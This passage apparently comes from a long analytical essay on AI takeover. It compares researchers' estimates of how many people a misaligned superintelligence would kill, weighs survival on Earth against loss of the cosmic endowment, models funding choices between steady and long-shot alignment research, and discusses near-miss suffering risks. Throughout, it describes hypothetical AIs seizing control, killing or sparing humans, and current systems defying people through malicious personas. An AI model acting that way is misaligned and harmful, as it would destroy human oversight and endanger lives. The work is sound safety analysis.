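The 35% row shows how much Greenblatt's estimate depends on AIs trading with civilisations they never meet. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough about humans to spare them. If AIs do care about such trade, he gave about a 75% chance that it would be a sufficient reason. A reader who finds such trade far-fetched but accepts everything else he says should therefore expect about four in five people to die.

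The last row uses the midpoint of another reader's estimate that there is at most a 10–15% chance of an AI having even a small motive, with only about 1% on the AI's own preferences. Like Soares, this reader thinks developers would have to get a great deal of alignment right to produce such concern, and adds that if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI that takes over will have typical values, but it is weaker if, as Christiano argues, a trace of concern is easy to produce by accident.

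In the same comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the second figure is also for expansion alone, as the context suggests, the same method gives expected deaths of about 56% of people.

### Rival estimates

Levin argues in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, that superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population, an 8% chance that it kills 1% to 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. He puts expected deaths given takeover at around 89% of the population.

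Levin doesn't explain how he gets from the first three figures to the last. They are consistent if he counts only cases where more than 1% of people die as takeovers, and if half the population dies on average in the middle group. Expected deaths are then (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%. Greenblatt also counts takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 29 of Levin's 63 points were takeovers of that kind, his figure would fall to 33 / 66 = 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. Much of the gap between them could therefore come from what they count as a takeover.

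They still disagree about how likely a death toll in the middle of the range is. Levin thinks people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences such as armies and hospitals to limit the damage until they collapse, after which deaths would rise steeply. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

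The comparison with airliners is weak because all the passengers are in the same crash, while people are spread across the planet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population without killing everyone. Levin could answer that nothing was directing the plague to kill everyone. His argument is more convincing for an AI that sees people as a threat than for one whose early industry or weapons happen to kill them.

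Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate carefully. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests, however few resources sparing them would take.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. His figure is the probability of billions of deaths, which isn't quite the same quantity as Greenblatt's 50%. If half of takeovers killed three-quarters of humanity on average and the rest killed nobody, the expected share of people killed would be about 38%. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano says only that "most people could die" if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence. He adds that his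 numerical estimates of the risk express subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

People often estimate the chance of a catastrophe without assuming a takeover. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano gave that figure in November 2026. Multiplying it by Greenblatt's 50% chance that a typical person dies if a takeover happens gives about a 5% chance of dying from a takeover within the year, though this combines two people's guesses. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If takeover were the only cause of extinction and Greenblatt were right that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing it, Hubinger's estimate would imply a chance of takeover of over 40%.

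Polls add little evidence here. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, by Jain, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters surveyed in 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but they weren't asked to assume a takeover. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, has separate questions on mass death and on humans losing power without mass death. The median answer to each was 15%, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level ability. But only 12 people answered the first question, and between five and seven answered the second.

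### How much the number should change

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures should change few decisions. On typical views, he says, people should probably act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Even if humanity survived, humans would have lost power, and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Levin agrees that the dispute doesn't matter for most decisions. Christiano says he hasn't thought much about it, because a 10% chance of billions of deaths would already be unacceptable.

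The numbers matter more to someone choosing between ways to save people alive today. Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Protection against engineered pandemics might be one. Such measures are worth much more if many takeovers would leave survivors than if the AIs that eventually win will kill everyone anyway.

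## Humanity survives but AI holds the rest of the universe

Two people who agree about how many would die in an AI takeover can still disagree about how good the future would be if everyone survived. To isolate that disagreement, suppose we knew that an AI would take over and spare everyone now alive. These people would run their own affairs on Earth and live long, healthy and happy lives, while the AI would use the rest of the reachable universe for ends that no human would value.

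### A billionth of everything is far more than a planet

The AI would probably lose less than a billionth of the universe's reachable resources by sparing humanity. Humanity would keep only Earth, which is much less than the AI would lose, because most of the loss is galaxies that drift beyond anyone's reach while the AI protects Earth.

Comparing these amounts requires a rough count of the stars within reach. Ord calculates that we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can now see. In *A Map of the Universe* (2005), Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues estimate that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10²². The figures below assume 10²¹. If the true count is ten times higher, each number of stars below is too, but the comparisons stay much the same.

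A billionth of 10²¹ stars is a trillion stars, or about 20 galaxies of average size. Shared equally among 8 billion people, that would be about 125 stars each. Earth, by contrast, receives less than a billionth of the light of a single star.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything for people could do much more than spare them. If protecting Earth delayed it by a year, it would lose about 3 galaxies, and it could give people another 17 and still stay within that billionth. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that an AI could avoid confining people to the solar system, or to primitive technology, while giving up little. Whether it would do so depends on its goals for people, since an AI whose only goal is that they not die will stop once Earth is safe.

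### Three ways to score the outcome

The simplest yardstick is the welfare of people now alive. On this measure the outcome is close to ideal, because we have assumed that their lives go well. They might have done better still with a share of the stars. Dividing the whole endowment equally would give each person about 125 billion of them, but it is hard to see what most people would do with so many. (Someone who hopes to live for a trillion years would at least need a star that outlasts the Sun.)

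Their descendants could do well too. If Earth stayed habitable for another billion years and supported 8 billion people at a time, each living for a century, about 8 × 10¹⁶ people would live on it, more than half a million times as many as have lived so far.

Suppose instead that value is proportional to resources, so that twice as many stars, used equally well, are worth twice as much. If the whole endowment scores 1, a billionth of it scores 10⁻⁹. Earth alone scores 10⁻²¹, even if we count it as a whole star. Both scores are close to zero, although the first represents 20 galaxies full of happy people.

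A third yardstick assumes diminishing returns to resources. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value. Starting from one star, it takes 12 tenfold increases to reach a trillion stars, which is a billionth of the endowment, and 21 to reach the whole endowment. A billionth of the endowment therefore scores 12/21, or about 57%. Earth alone, counted as one star, still scores zero.

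The 57% depends on starting the logarithmic scale at one star, so that anything at or below one star scores zero. The scale has to start above zero because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make extinction infinitely bad. Other starting points give very different scores.

| Where the scale starts | Earth's sunlight | The whole Sun | A billionth of the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
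| 100 watts, about what one human body uses | 33% | 54% | 80% |
| Earth's sunlight | 0 | 31% | 70% |
| One star | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| One average galaxy | 0 | 0 | 13% |

We can't determine which row to use from astronomy. Someone who already thinks a single flourishing planet contains a good part of what matters will choose a low starting point, and someone who doesn't will choose a high one. The scale can therefore express an opinion about the value of bare survival without providing evidence for it.

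### Should twice as many stars be worth twice as much?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define the value of a future. They set the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. A future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. If keeping only Earth is worth 10⁻²¹, guaranteed survival on Earth is no better than near-certain extinction with a 1 in 10²¹ chance of the best feasible future.

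Most people would find this absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a milder example, a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better. They agree that this conclusion can seem fanatical. They also point out that someone could accept that the gamble has more value and still think it wrong to take, for example because nobody should risk other people's lives this way.

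There is a serious argument against valuing galaxies on a logarithmic scale, though. Suppose one galaxy is already full of happy people and someone could fill another just like it. The people in the second galaxy would enjoy their lives as much as those in the first, and the two groups might never learn of each other. Yet on a logarithmic scale, the second galaxy would add much less value than the first. It seems odd that a good life would count for less just because distant strangers exist.

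Philosophers call a view "separable" if each part of the universe contributes its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, over large enough scales, only proportional views are separable. The best-known proportional view is total utilitarianism. An average utilitarian could rank a future in which humanity has only Earth near the top, as long as the AI's part of the universe contained no unhappy minds.

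The logarithmic scale gives up separability, and because it has no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous enough future can still outweigh a guarantee of a very good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore set views of this kind aside and consider views with a ceiling, on which no future can be worth more than some fixed amount.

### Views with a ceiling

A ceiling seems to be what someone needs if they think that survival on Earth would be worth a lot. If a happy solar system already gets most of the way to the maximum, losing the other stars can't matter very much. In an illustrative table, MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8 on views with a ceiling and 0.0001 on a view without one. (The second figure just stands for a very small positive number. A proportional view would put it far lower.)

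But the result depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose it limits how good the entire universe can be. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can see, and may be infinite, so it may contain a huge number of other civilisations. Anything that starts from Earth would then change the total value only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so value would be almost exactly proportional to resources, and Earth alone would again score close to zero.

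The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. This gives Earth a high score if the ceiling is low enough, but someone with this view might, strangely, prefer a plan even though an alternative gave the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. They would be accepting worse prospects for the universe so that humanity could make a difference.

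The high score also requires the AI's part of the universe to be neutral. If just one of its 10²¹ stars supported as much misery as Earth supports happiness, the two would cancel.

Giving humans 20 galaxies might not solve this problem. If we subtract misery from happiness before applying the limit, the misery around one star hardly matters. But if happiness and misery each have their own limit, the happiness in 20 galaxies is worth little more than the happiness on Earth, because Earth is already close to the limit. The misery around one star could still cancel most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more natural to count the two separately. They also note that subtracting first has an odd result too. If a universe contains enormous and nearly equal amounts of happiness and misery, adding one happy solar system could raise its value from that of extinction to almost the best possible.

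Many people will be unsure which of these views is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who gives equal credence to three views, two of which have a ceiling. If that person averages the scores, common-sense utopia gets about 0.53. Survival on Earth alone would score about the same if we also gave it 0.8 on the views with a ceiling.

Simple averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under that assumption, someone who learned this would have to give the view that value has no ceiling less than a billionth of its former influence on choices about outcomes of a fixed size. It would be strange to care so much less about each additional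 happy planet because there turned out to be room for more of them.

They prefer methods that put more at stake if value has no ceiling. If the gap matters a thousand times as much on that view as on each of the other two, the average score for survival on Earth drops from 0.53 to about 0.002. They don't claim to know which method is right, and nobody else seems to either. Still, a person who is two-thirds confident that Earth alone would be worth 0.8 could reasonably treat it as worth almost nothing.

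### What do people care about?

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity gets a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own. He hasn't thought much about which is most likely, because it "doesn't much matter" compared with securing the cosmic endowment.

One commenter objects that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Many people think Soares and Yudkowsky are predicting that everyone will almost certainly die. The commenter thinks that prediction is false and worries that it may not have been properly scrutinized because it could frighten people who care little about distant galaxies into working on the problem Soares cares about most. The commenter compares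 this to a climate activist claiming that everyone will soon die if countries miss their latest emissions target.

Soares rejects the charge because he does expect people to die. He agrees that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means people will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely. He also doubts that most people mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Many say so when asked, but he guesses that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

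Neither Soares nor the commenter gives evidence about what people want. MacAskill agrees with the commenter about present attitudes. He writes that most people care much more about avoiding a near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, and he treats this as a reason to work on flourishing, because others will neglect it. Soares could be right about what people would think after long reflection. Parents might come to care about the galaxies as well, but it would be surprising if reflection made them indifferent to whether their children lived. People who hear a warning today will judge it by what they care about today, so the commenter is right that the warning should make clear the difference between death and survival on Earth.

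Christiano agrees with each of them in part. He disputes Soares's confidence that everyone would die, but in the same comments he says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not only about whether people die. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that if people failed at alignment as badly as possible, the future would lose close to, but not quite, 100% of its value. So one can consistently think that people have a good chance of surviving a takeover and that it would still destroy nearly all the value the future could have had.

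### Could the AI's own projects be valuable?

So far we have assumed that nothing the AI does with the other stars has any value. If this is wrong, what it does there could matter more than anything that happens on Earth. Suppose the AI's stars produce, on average, only a millionth of the value they would produce if used ideally. Together they are then worth as much as 10¹⁵ ideally used stars, or 10¹⁵ times the value of Earth counted as a whole star. On the proportional scale, that is still only a millionth of the value of the best feasible future, but it scores 71% on the logarithmic scale that starts at one star.

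Christiano discussed this possibility in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI "unaligned" if it isn't trying to do what its makers want, so its own goals could be good or bad. He gives a deliberately implausible example in which people simulate the Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than our own, the people show it the real world and hand over control. These beings might be worthy successors even though nobody gave them human goals.

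A commenter replied that we would be willing to hand over control only because we expected the simulated beings to share enough of our values. On this view, an AI that nobody designed to be aligned is valuable only if it turns out to be aligned anyway. The disagreement is partly about words. If alignment means matching what humanity would want on reflection, and humanity would on reflection be glad of such successors, then they are at least partly aligned, however they came about.

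Christiano doesn't think that just any AI would be a good successor, and he argues that AIs made in the usual way could well have little moral value. He disagrees with a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose. People with this intuition accept that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad successor, but they don't think anyone is likely to build one.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the opposite complaint, that low estimates often rest on a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI's preferences will be alien or random without extraordinary efforts. Barnett instead thinks unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and, because developers train them on human data, will largely share our social and moral concepts.

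This is a fair objection to treating the paperclip maximiser as the typical case, but an AI could be conscious and understand human morality and still use the universe for something worthless. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano says that an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. That seems right for an AI that controls whole galaxies, since its preferences determine what happens to everything else in them. He also doubts that much value would arise by accident. An AI might want to fill space with objects that happened to be conscious and enjoy existing, but he expects the total value of their experiences to be small if nobody was trying to make them good.

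MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of how value is distributed supports this doubt. They argue that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per star than almost any others. As evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Applying this result to galaxies is a large extrapolation. But if they are right, an AI that isn't aiming at value is unlikely to come close to the best uses, and even a millionth of the ideal might overestimate the value it would produce.

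The AI's projects could also be worse than nothing. Evolution may have produced pain because it was a simple way to guide an animal's behaviour. If pain is also the most efficient way to control worker minds, an AI that didn't care about suffering might create enormous numbers of minds that could suffer. On the proportional scale, even a very low rate of misery across 10²¹ stars would outweigh all the happiness on one planet.

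Even an AI whose projects contained no minds might do harm by taking up space. Another commenter on Christiano's essay points out that if valuable alien life could arise in the region we can reach, an expanding AI of no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed all humans, because the war would leave the other stars for someone else. If those aliens would have used even a few of the stars well, then on the proportional scale, a future in which everyone on Earth lives happily while the AI holds the rest of the universe is worse than one in which humanity destroys itself before building the AI.

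## Choosing between steady and long-shot research under different payoff curves

Which research is best to do can depend on the shape of the payoff curve. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, and the result will determine how well the first AI able to take over the world is aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The steady project improves known methods and is certain to bring alignment to 0.5. The long shot, perhaps an attempt at a new theory of how an AI acquires its goals, has a 10% chance of bringing alignment to 0.95 and will otherwise leave it at 0.2.

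These numbers are invented. The long shot brings alignment to (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.275 on average, so a funder who wanted the highest average alignment would choose the steady project. But the funder cares about how good the outcome is, and alignment of 0.5 might produce a future worth half as much as the best feasible one, or worth nothing. In the table, a worthless future scores 0, the best feasible one scores 1, and s is the value of bare survival.

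| Payoff curve | Steady project | Long shot | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 1 from 0.9 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Long shot |
| Straight line: value equals alignment | 0.50 | 0.275 | Steady project |
| Ledge: s from 0.3 upwards, 1 from 0.9 upwards | s | 0.10 | Steady project if s is above 0.10 |
| The AI spares people at any level of alignment: s below 0.9, 1 from there upwards | s | 0.10 + 0.9s | Long shot if s is below 1 |

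On the step curve, the long shot is better because it has a 10% chance of reaching the step, while the steady project has none. On the curve with a ledge, the steady project is certain to save everyone's life, while the long shot has a 90% chance of saving nobody. People who value the future in proportion to its resources put s near zero, so they should choose the long shot. Anyone who thinks bare survival is worth a lot should choose the steady project.

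In the last row, the AI spares people however badly aligned it is, perhaps in a trade with a distant civilisation. People then survive whichever project the funder chooses, and the long shot adds a 10% chance of the best future. The long shot's advantage is 0.1 × (1 − s), which is positive for every s below 1.

### Does steady work make survival likelier?

The possibility that AI will spare humanity therefore favours steady work only if that work makes it more likely that AI will do so. For that to happen in this example, the ledge has to start above 0.2, where a failed long shot ends up, and no higher than 0.5.

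Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. That might put the ledge at 0.8, where the steady project can't reach it. Christiano thinks a trace of kindness could easily arise by accident, which might put the ledge below 0.2. They disagree about whether people will survive, but on either assumption the funder should choose the long shot. (Work that stopped later training from removing that kindness would make survival likelier, and would count in favour of the steady project.)

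More realistically, each project changes the probability that the AI spares people. Suppose bare survival is worth 0.5, and the AI has a 50% chance of sparing people if the long shot fails. The long shot is then worth 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.325. The steady project is better only if it raises the chance of sparing above 65%. If bare survival is worth less than about 0.18, the steady project would be worse even if it guaranteed that the AI spared people.

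The choice between projects depends mostly on how much each changes the chance of survival, and much less on how high that chance already is. This may be one reason why, as Greenblatt says, moderate disagreements about the death toll of a takeover should change few decisions.

### A threshold at an unknown height

So far the funder has known where the step is, but nobody knows this about real AI. Suppose outcomes are all-or-nothing and the step is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An AI aligned to 0.5 then has a 50% chance of being good enough, and an AI aligned to 0.2 has a 20% chance. Expected value equals alignment, as it does on the straight line, even though the future will turn out either excellent or worthless. The steady project therefore has the higher expected value, 0.50 compared with 0.275.

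The funder doesn't need to be this uncertain to prefer the steady project. Suppose they think there is an 89% chance that the threshold is 0.9 and an 11% chance that it is 0.4. The steady project succeeds only if the threshold is 0.4, so it is worth 0.11. The long shot succeeds only if it reaches 0.95, which has a 10% chance, so it is worth 0.10. With these two possible thresholds, the long shot is at least as good only if the funder is at least 90% confident that the threshold is 0.9.

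If outcomes are all-or-nothing, gambles are therefore the better choice only for people who believe that ordinary methods can't reach the threshold. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid catastrophe, disputes that belief. It argues that if developers train AI in roughly the current way, with humans judging its behaviour, danger is likely by default but not certain. Someone who thinks ordinary methods have at least a 30% chance of being enough should choose the steady project over this long shot, even if they think a partly good future is impossible.

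A step-shaped payoff curve is also a strong reason to avoid gambles once alignment is safely past the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 0.9 and the steady project would bring alignment to 0.92, choosing the long shot would mean giving up certain success for a 10% chance of it.

### Which way the curve bends

On a convex payoff curve, each improvement in alignment adds more value than the one before, while on a concave curve each adds less. By Jensen's inequality, a gamble with the same average alignment as a certain result is at least as good on a convex curve and at most as good on a concave one. On a straight line, they are equally good.

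The long shot beats the steady project only if the payoff curve is strongly convex, because the long shot's average alignment is much lower. The table separates the effect of risk from the effect of that lower average by adding an imaginary safe project that gives 0.275 for certain. In the formulas, q is alignment.

| Value of the outcome | Safe project (0.275) | Long shot | Steady project (0.5) |
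|---|---|---|---|
| √q, concave | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| q, a straight line | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| q², convex | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| q⁴, more convex | 0.006 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| q¹⁰, extremely convex | 0.000002 | 0.060 | 0.001 |

The long shot beats the safe project if the curve is at all convex, but it beats the steady project only once the curve is about as convex as q⁴. The last row assumes that the future's value is the product of ten factors, each exactly as good as the AI's alignment. A funder who thinks human goods multiply like this has a reason to back the long shot even without a sharp threshold.

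The calculation changes if the funder can pay for several long shots and use the best result. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, and their value on the straight line is 0.51, slightly more than the steady project's. With ten attempts, the chance is 65% and the value is 0.69. Paying for the steady project ten times would presumably produce much the same improvements each time. But to benefit from the ten long shots, someone has to recognise which theory is right before anyone uses a wrong one to build a superintelligence.

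### Outcomes worse than extinction

None of these curves goes below zero. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI whose makers almost succeed in aligning it could cause far more suffering than one that makes paperclips. He calls such cases near misses and gives two deliberately simple examples.

In one scenario, an AI has a perfect description of everything humans value, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI minimises what it should have maximised and fills the galaxies it can reach with torment. Developers could guard against this with error-correcting memory and independent checks, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done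 no harm.

In his other example, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that have severe depression or anxiety. The suffering would be much less intense than with a reversed sign, because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but it would still be enormous.

Tomasik concludes that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, an AI's goals have nothing to do with people, and with perfect research, the AI has the intended goals, so neither case produces a near miss. Whether further research increases the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

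In the funder's choice, suppose the step stays at 0.9 but the future is worth −h when alignment is between 0.4 and 0.9. The steady project now brings alignment into that range, so it is worth −h, which is worse than doing nothing. The long shot is still worth 0.10 because its failures leave alignment at 0.2, below that range.

The long shot may be riskier than that, because an attempt to reach 0.95 could easily end at 0.85. If a tenth of its apparent successes fall just short of the threshold, the long shot's value is 0.09 − 0.01h. If h is above 9, that value is negative and the funder should support neither project. Someone who thinks the worst future is about as bad as the best is good would put h at 1 or less and still choose the long shot, but someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness might put h in the thousands.

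The dip could also be very narrow. If the payoff curve is otherwise the straight line, and the steady project has a 1% chance of producing an AI with a reversed goal while the long shot has no such risk, the steady project is worth (0.99 × 0.5) − 0.01h, where h is the harm from a reversed goal. This is still more than the long shot's 0.275 as long as h is below 22.

People whose main aim is to reduce suffering have more to lose if an AI's goal is reversed. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that minimised suffering perfectly could remove only that millionth, while one with the reversed goal would create the maximum. On this simple calculation, giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. Someone who wants more happiness has less of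 this problem, because if happiness is rare by default, there is little to lose.

Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses would cause more suffering overall than other kinds of AI. A paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony because the simulations were useful, while an AI with nearly human values might refuse. A near miss could also lead an AI to create far fewer conscious beings. Sotala and Gloor are more confident about the wider danger. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), they argue that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

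A funder who worries about the dip can fund research on how to avoid near misses rather than oppose alignment research. Tomasik thinks such research would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of ordinary alignment work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* similarly includes principles for designing safe AI among the work that could reduce risks of astronomical suffering ("s-risks"). Such work could make the dip shallower or make a failed project less likely to land there.

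### Could safety work postpone failure and make it worse?

The funder has also assumed that research affects how well AI is aligned but not how powerful it is when it fails. In *AI Safety* (2025), a different paper from *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work may do harm by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would climb higher and die when she fell instead of breaking a few bones.

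Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI is certain to fail, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we do safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

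Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance fluctuations would eventually lead to a disaster.

This is a good reason to doubt that safety work will prevent every failure, but the argument works only if early failures also make later ones substantially less likely. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late failure does 10. If safety work prevents the early failure but the late one is certain, the expected harm is 10. Without safety work, people suffer the early failure and may still carry on building more powerful AI. If the late failure remains certain, the expected harm is 11,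 so the safety work was worth doing. If the early failure instead frightens people into halving the chance of a late one, the expected harm without safety work is 1 + 5 = 6, so safety work does more harm than good.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a version of this reply. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but obviously you should still save it. They answer that AI may differ from this case, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That could be true of AI, but it is a prediction about how people would respond to a disaster.

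One forum reader asks whether the paper assumes its conclusion. Another points out that it leaves out the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky are arguing for, which is to stop building more powerful AI. In the climbing example, this would mean persuading the climber to come down.

The second premise might also be false. The forum post *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) considers only cases where a misaligned AI eventually defeats humanity. A barely superhuman AI might have to fight a long war, and might use humans the way humans use farm animals because it couldn't yet build anything better. A far more capable AI would have no use for humans and could kill everyone within days. If AI would win either way, postponing failure would therefore reduce suffering. But an AI that fails early enough might lose, and its attempt might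 serve as a warning. The post accepts this as the best objection to its practical advice. If both claims are right, the worst time to fail is when AI has just become strong enough to win.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also use the rule about convex curves to argue that measures to limit the damage could increase expected harm by making the time of failure harder to predict, even if the average time stays the same. Suppose harm is the square of the AI's power. A failure at power 4 does 16 units of harm. If failure is equally likely at power 2 or power 6, the average power is still 4, but the expected harm is (4 + 36) / 2 = 20.

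This works only while harm keeps growing. If 16 units means that everyone is dead and nothing worse can happen, the same gamble gives an average harm of (4 + 16) / 2 = 10, so the uncertainty helps. They acknowledge that a cap on damage would limit their argument but doubt that one exists, since an AI could also torture people. Someone who expects failure to kill everyone but do nothing worse should therefore welcome measures that make its timing less predictable, because an early failure might be survivable.

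Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and politicians, who are unlikely to allow an AI's release until those problems appear solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may allow the release while they remain unsolved. Solving only the obvious problems therefore speeds up the release and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. He recommends working on the obscure problems or making them obvious.

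Suppose the long shot is already under way, and the steady project would bring the AI's release forward enough to cut the long shot's chance of success from 10% to 5%. On the step curve, adding the steady project halves the value, from 0.10 to 0.05. On the straight line, the earlier release matters little. Adding the steady project still raises the value from 0.275 to about 0.52, because developers can fall back on its result if the long shot fails.

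Dai's argument also depends on leaders delaying AI releases until the problems they can see are solved. A commenter doubts that they will, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AI with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults doesn't bring the release forward much. Dai also mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve obvious problems in current models before they can learn to solve obscure ones.

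### Scoring work by the odds of survival

Yudkowsky thinks the threshold is far beyond ordinary reach. In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and proposed that people judge their work by how much it raises the log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. A project earns one point of what he calls dignity each time it doubles these odds.

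On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% earns one point, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first is a gain of one percentage point and the second a gain of 17. The log scale makes progress visible to people who think survival is very unlikely and might otherwise give up. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as changing the goal from humanity's survival, which can only succeed or fail, to raising the log odds of survival, which can succeed to any degree. The post adds that changing one's goals is risky.

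For a single choice, log odds and ordinary probability always rank the options the same way, because one rises whenever the other does. On the step curve, the steady project has no chance of success and the long shot has a 10% chance, so the long shot scores higher on both. The two rankings can differ when someone averages scores over different ways the world might be.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. One project would raise the 50% to 60% if alignment is easy, and another would double the odds if alignment is hard. If each project is scored within its own scenario, the second earns more points on Yudkowsky's log-odds score, 1 against 0.58. But it raises the overall chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, while the first raises it by five. Anyone using the score should therefore work out the overall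 chance of survival before converting it to log odds.

In the essay, Yudkowsky warns against desperate gambles. He objects to people who say that a clever scheme is worth trying because everyone is doomed if it fails. They tend to make one convenient assumption after another, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He thinks that in a field this complicated and untested, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has almost none.

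Suppose this kind of optimism has led the funder to estimate the long shot's chance of success at 10% when it is really 1%. If the threshold is certainly 0.9, the long shot is still better, by 0.01 to 0. But a 2% chance that the threshold is 0.4 would now make the steady project better. Overconfidence about long shots therefore matters most to people who are slightly unsure where the threshold is, and nearly everyone should be unsure.

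*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but rejects the "dying with dignity" framing as demotivating. It suggests "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Under either framing, people should look for work that raises the chance of success, and the disagreement is about which framing will keep them doing it.

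### What a single scale leaves out

All these calculations measure alignment with one number, which can mislead, as Tomasik's example of an AI with a reversed goal shows. That AI is one small error away from perfect alignment, yet its goals match ours about as poorly as possible. Placing near misses between 0.4 and 0.9 makes sense if the scale measures how close the research came to succeeding, but not if it measures how well the AI's goals match ours.

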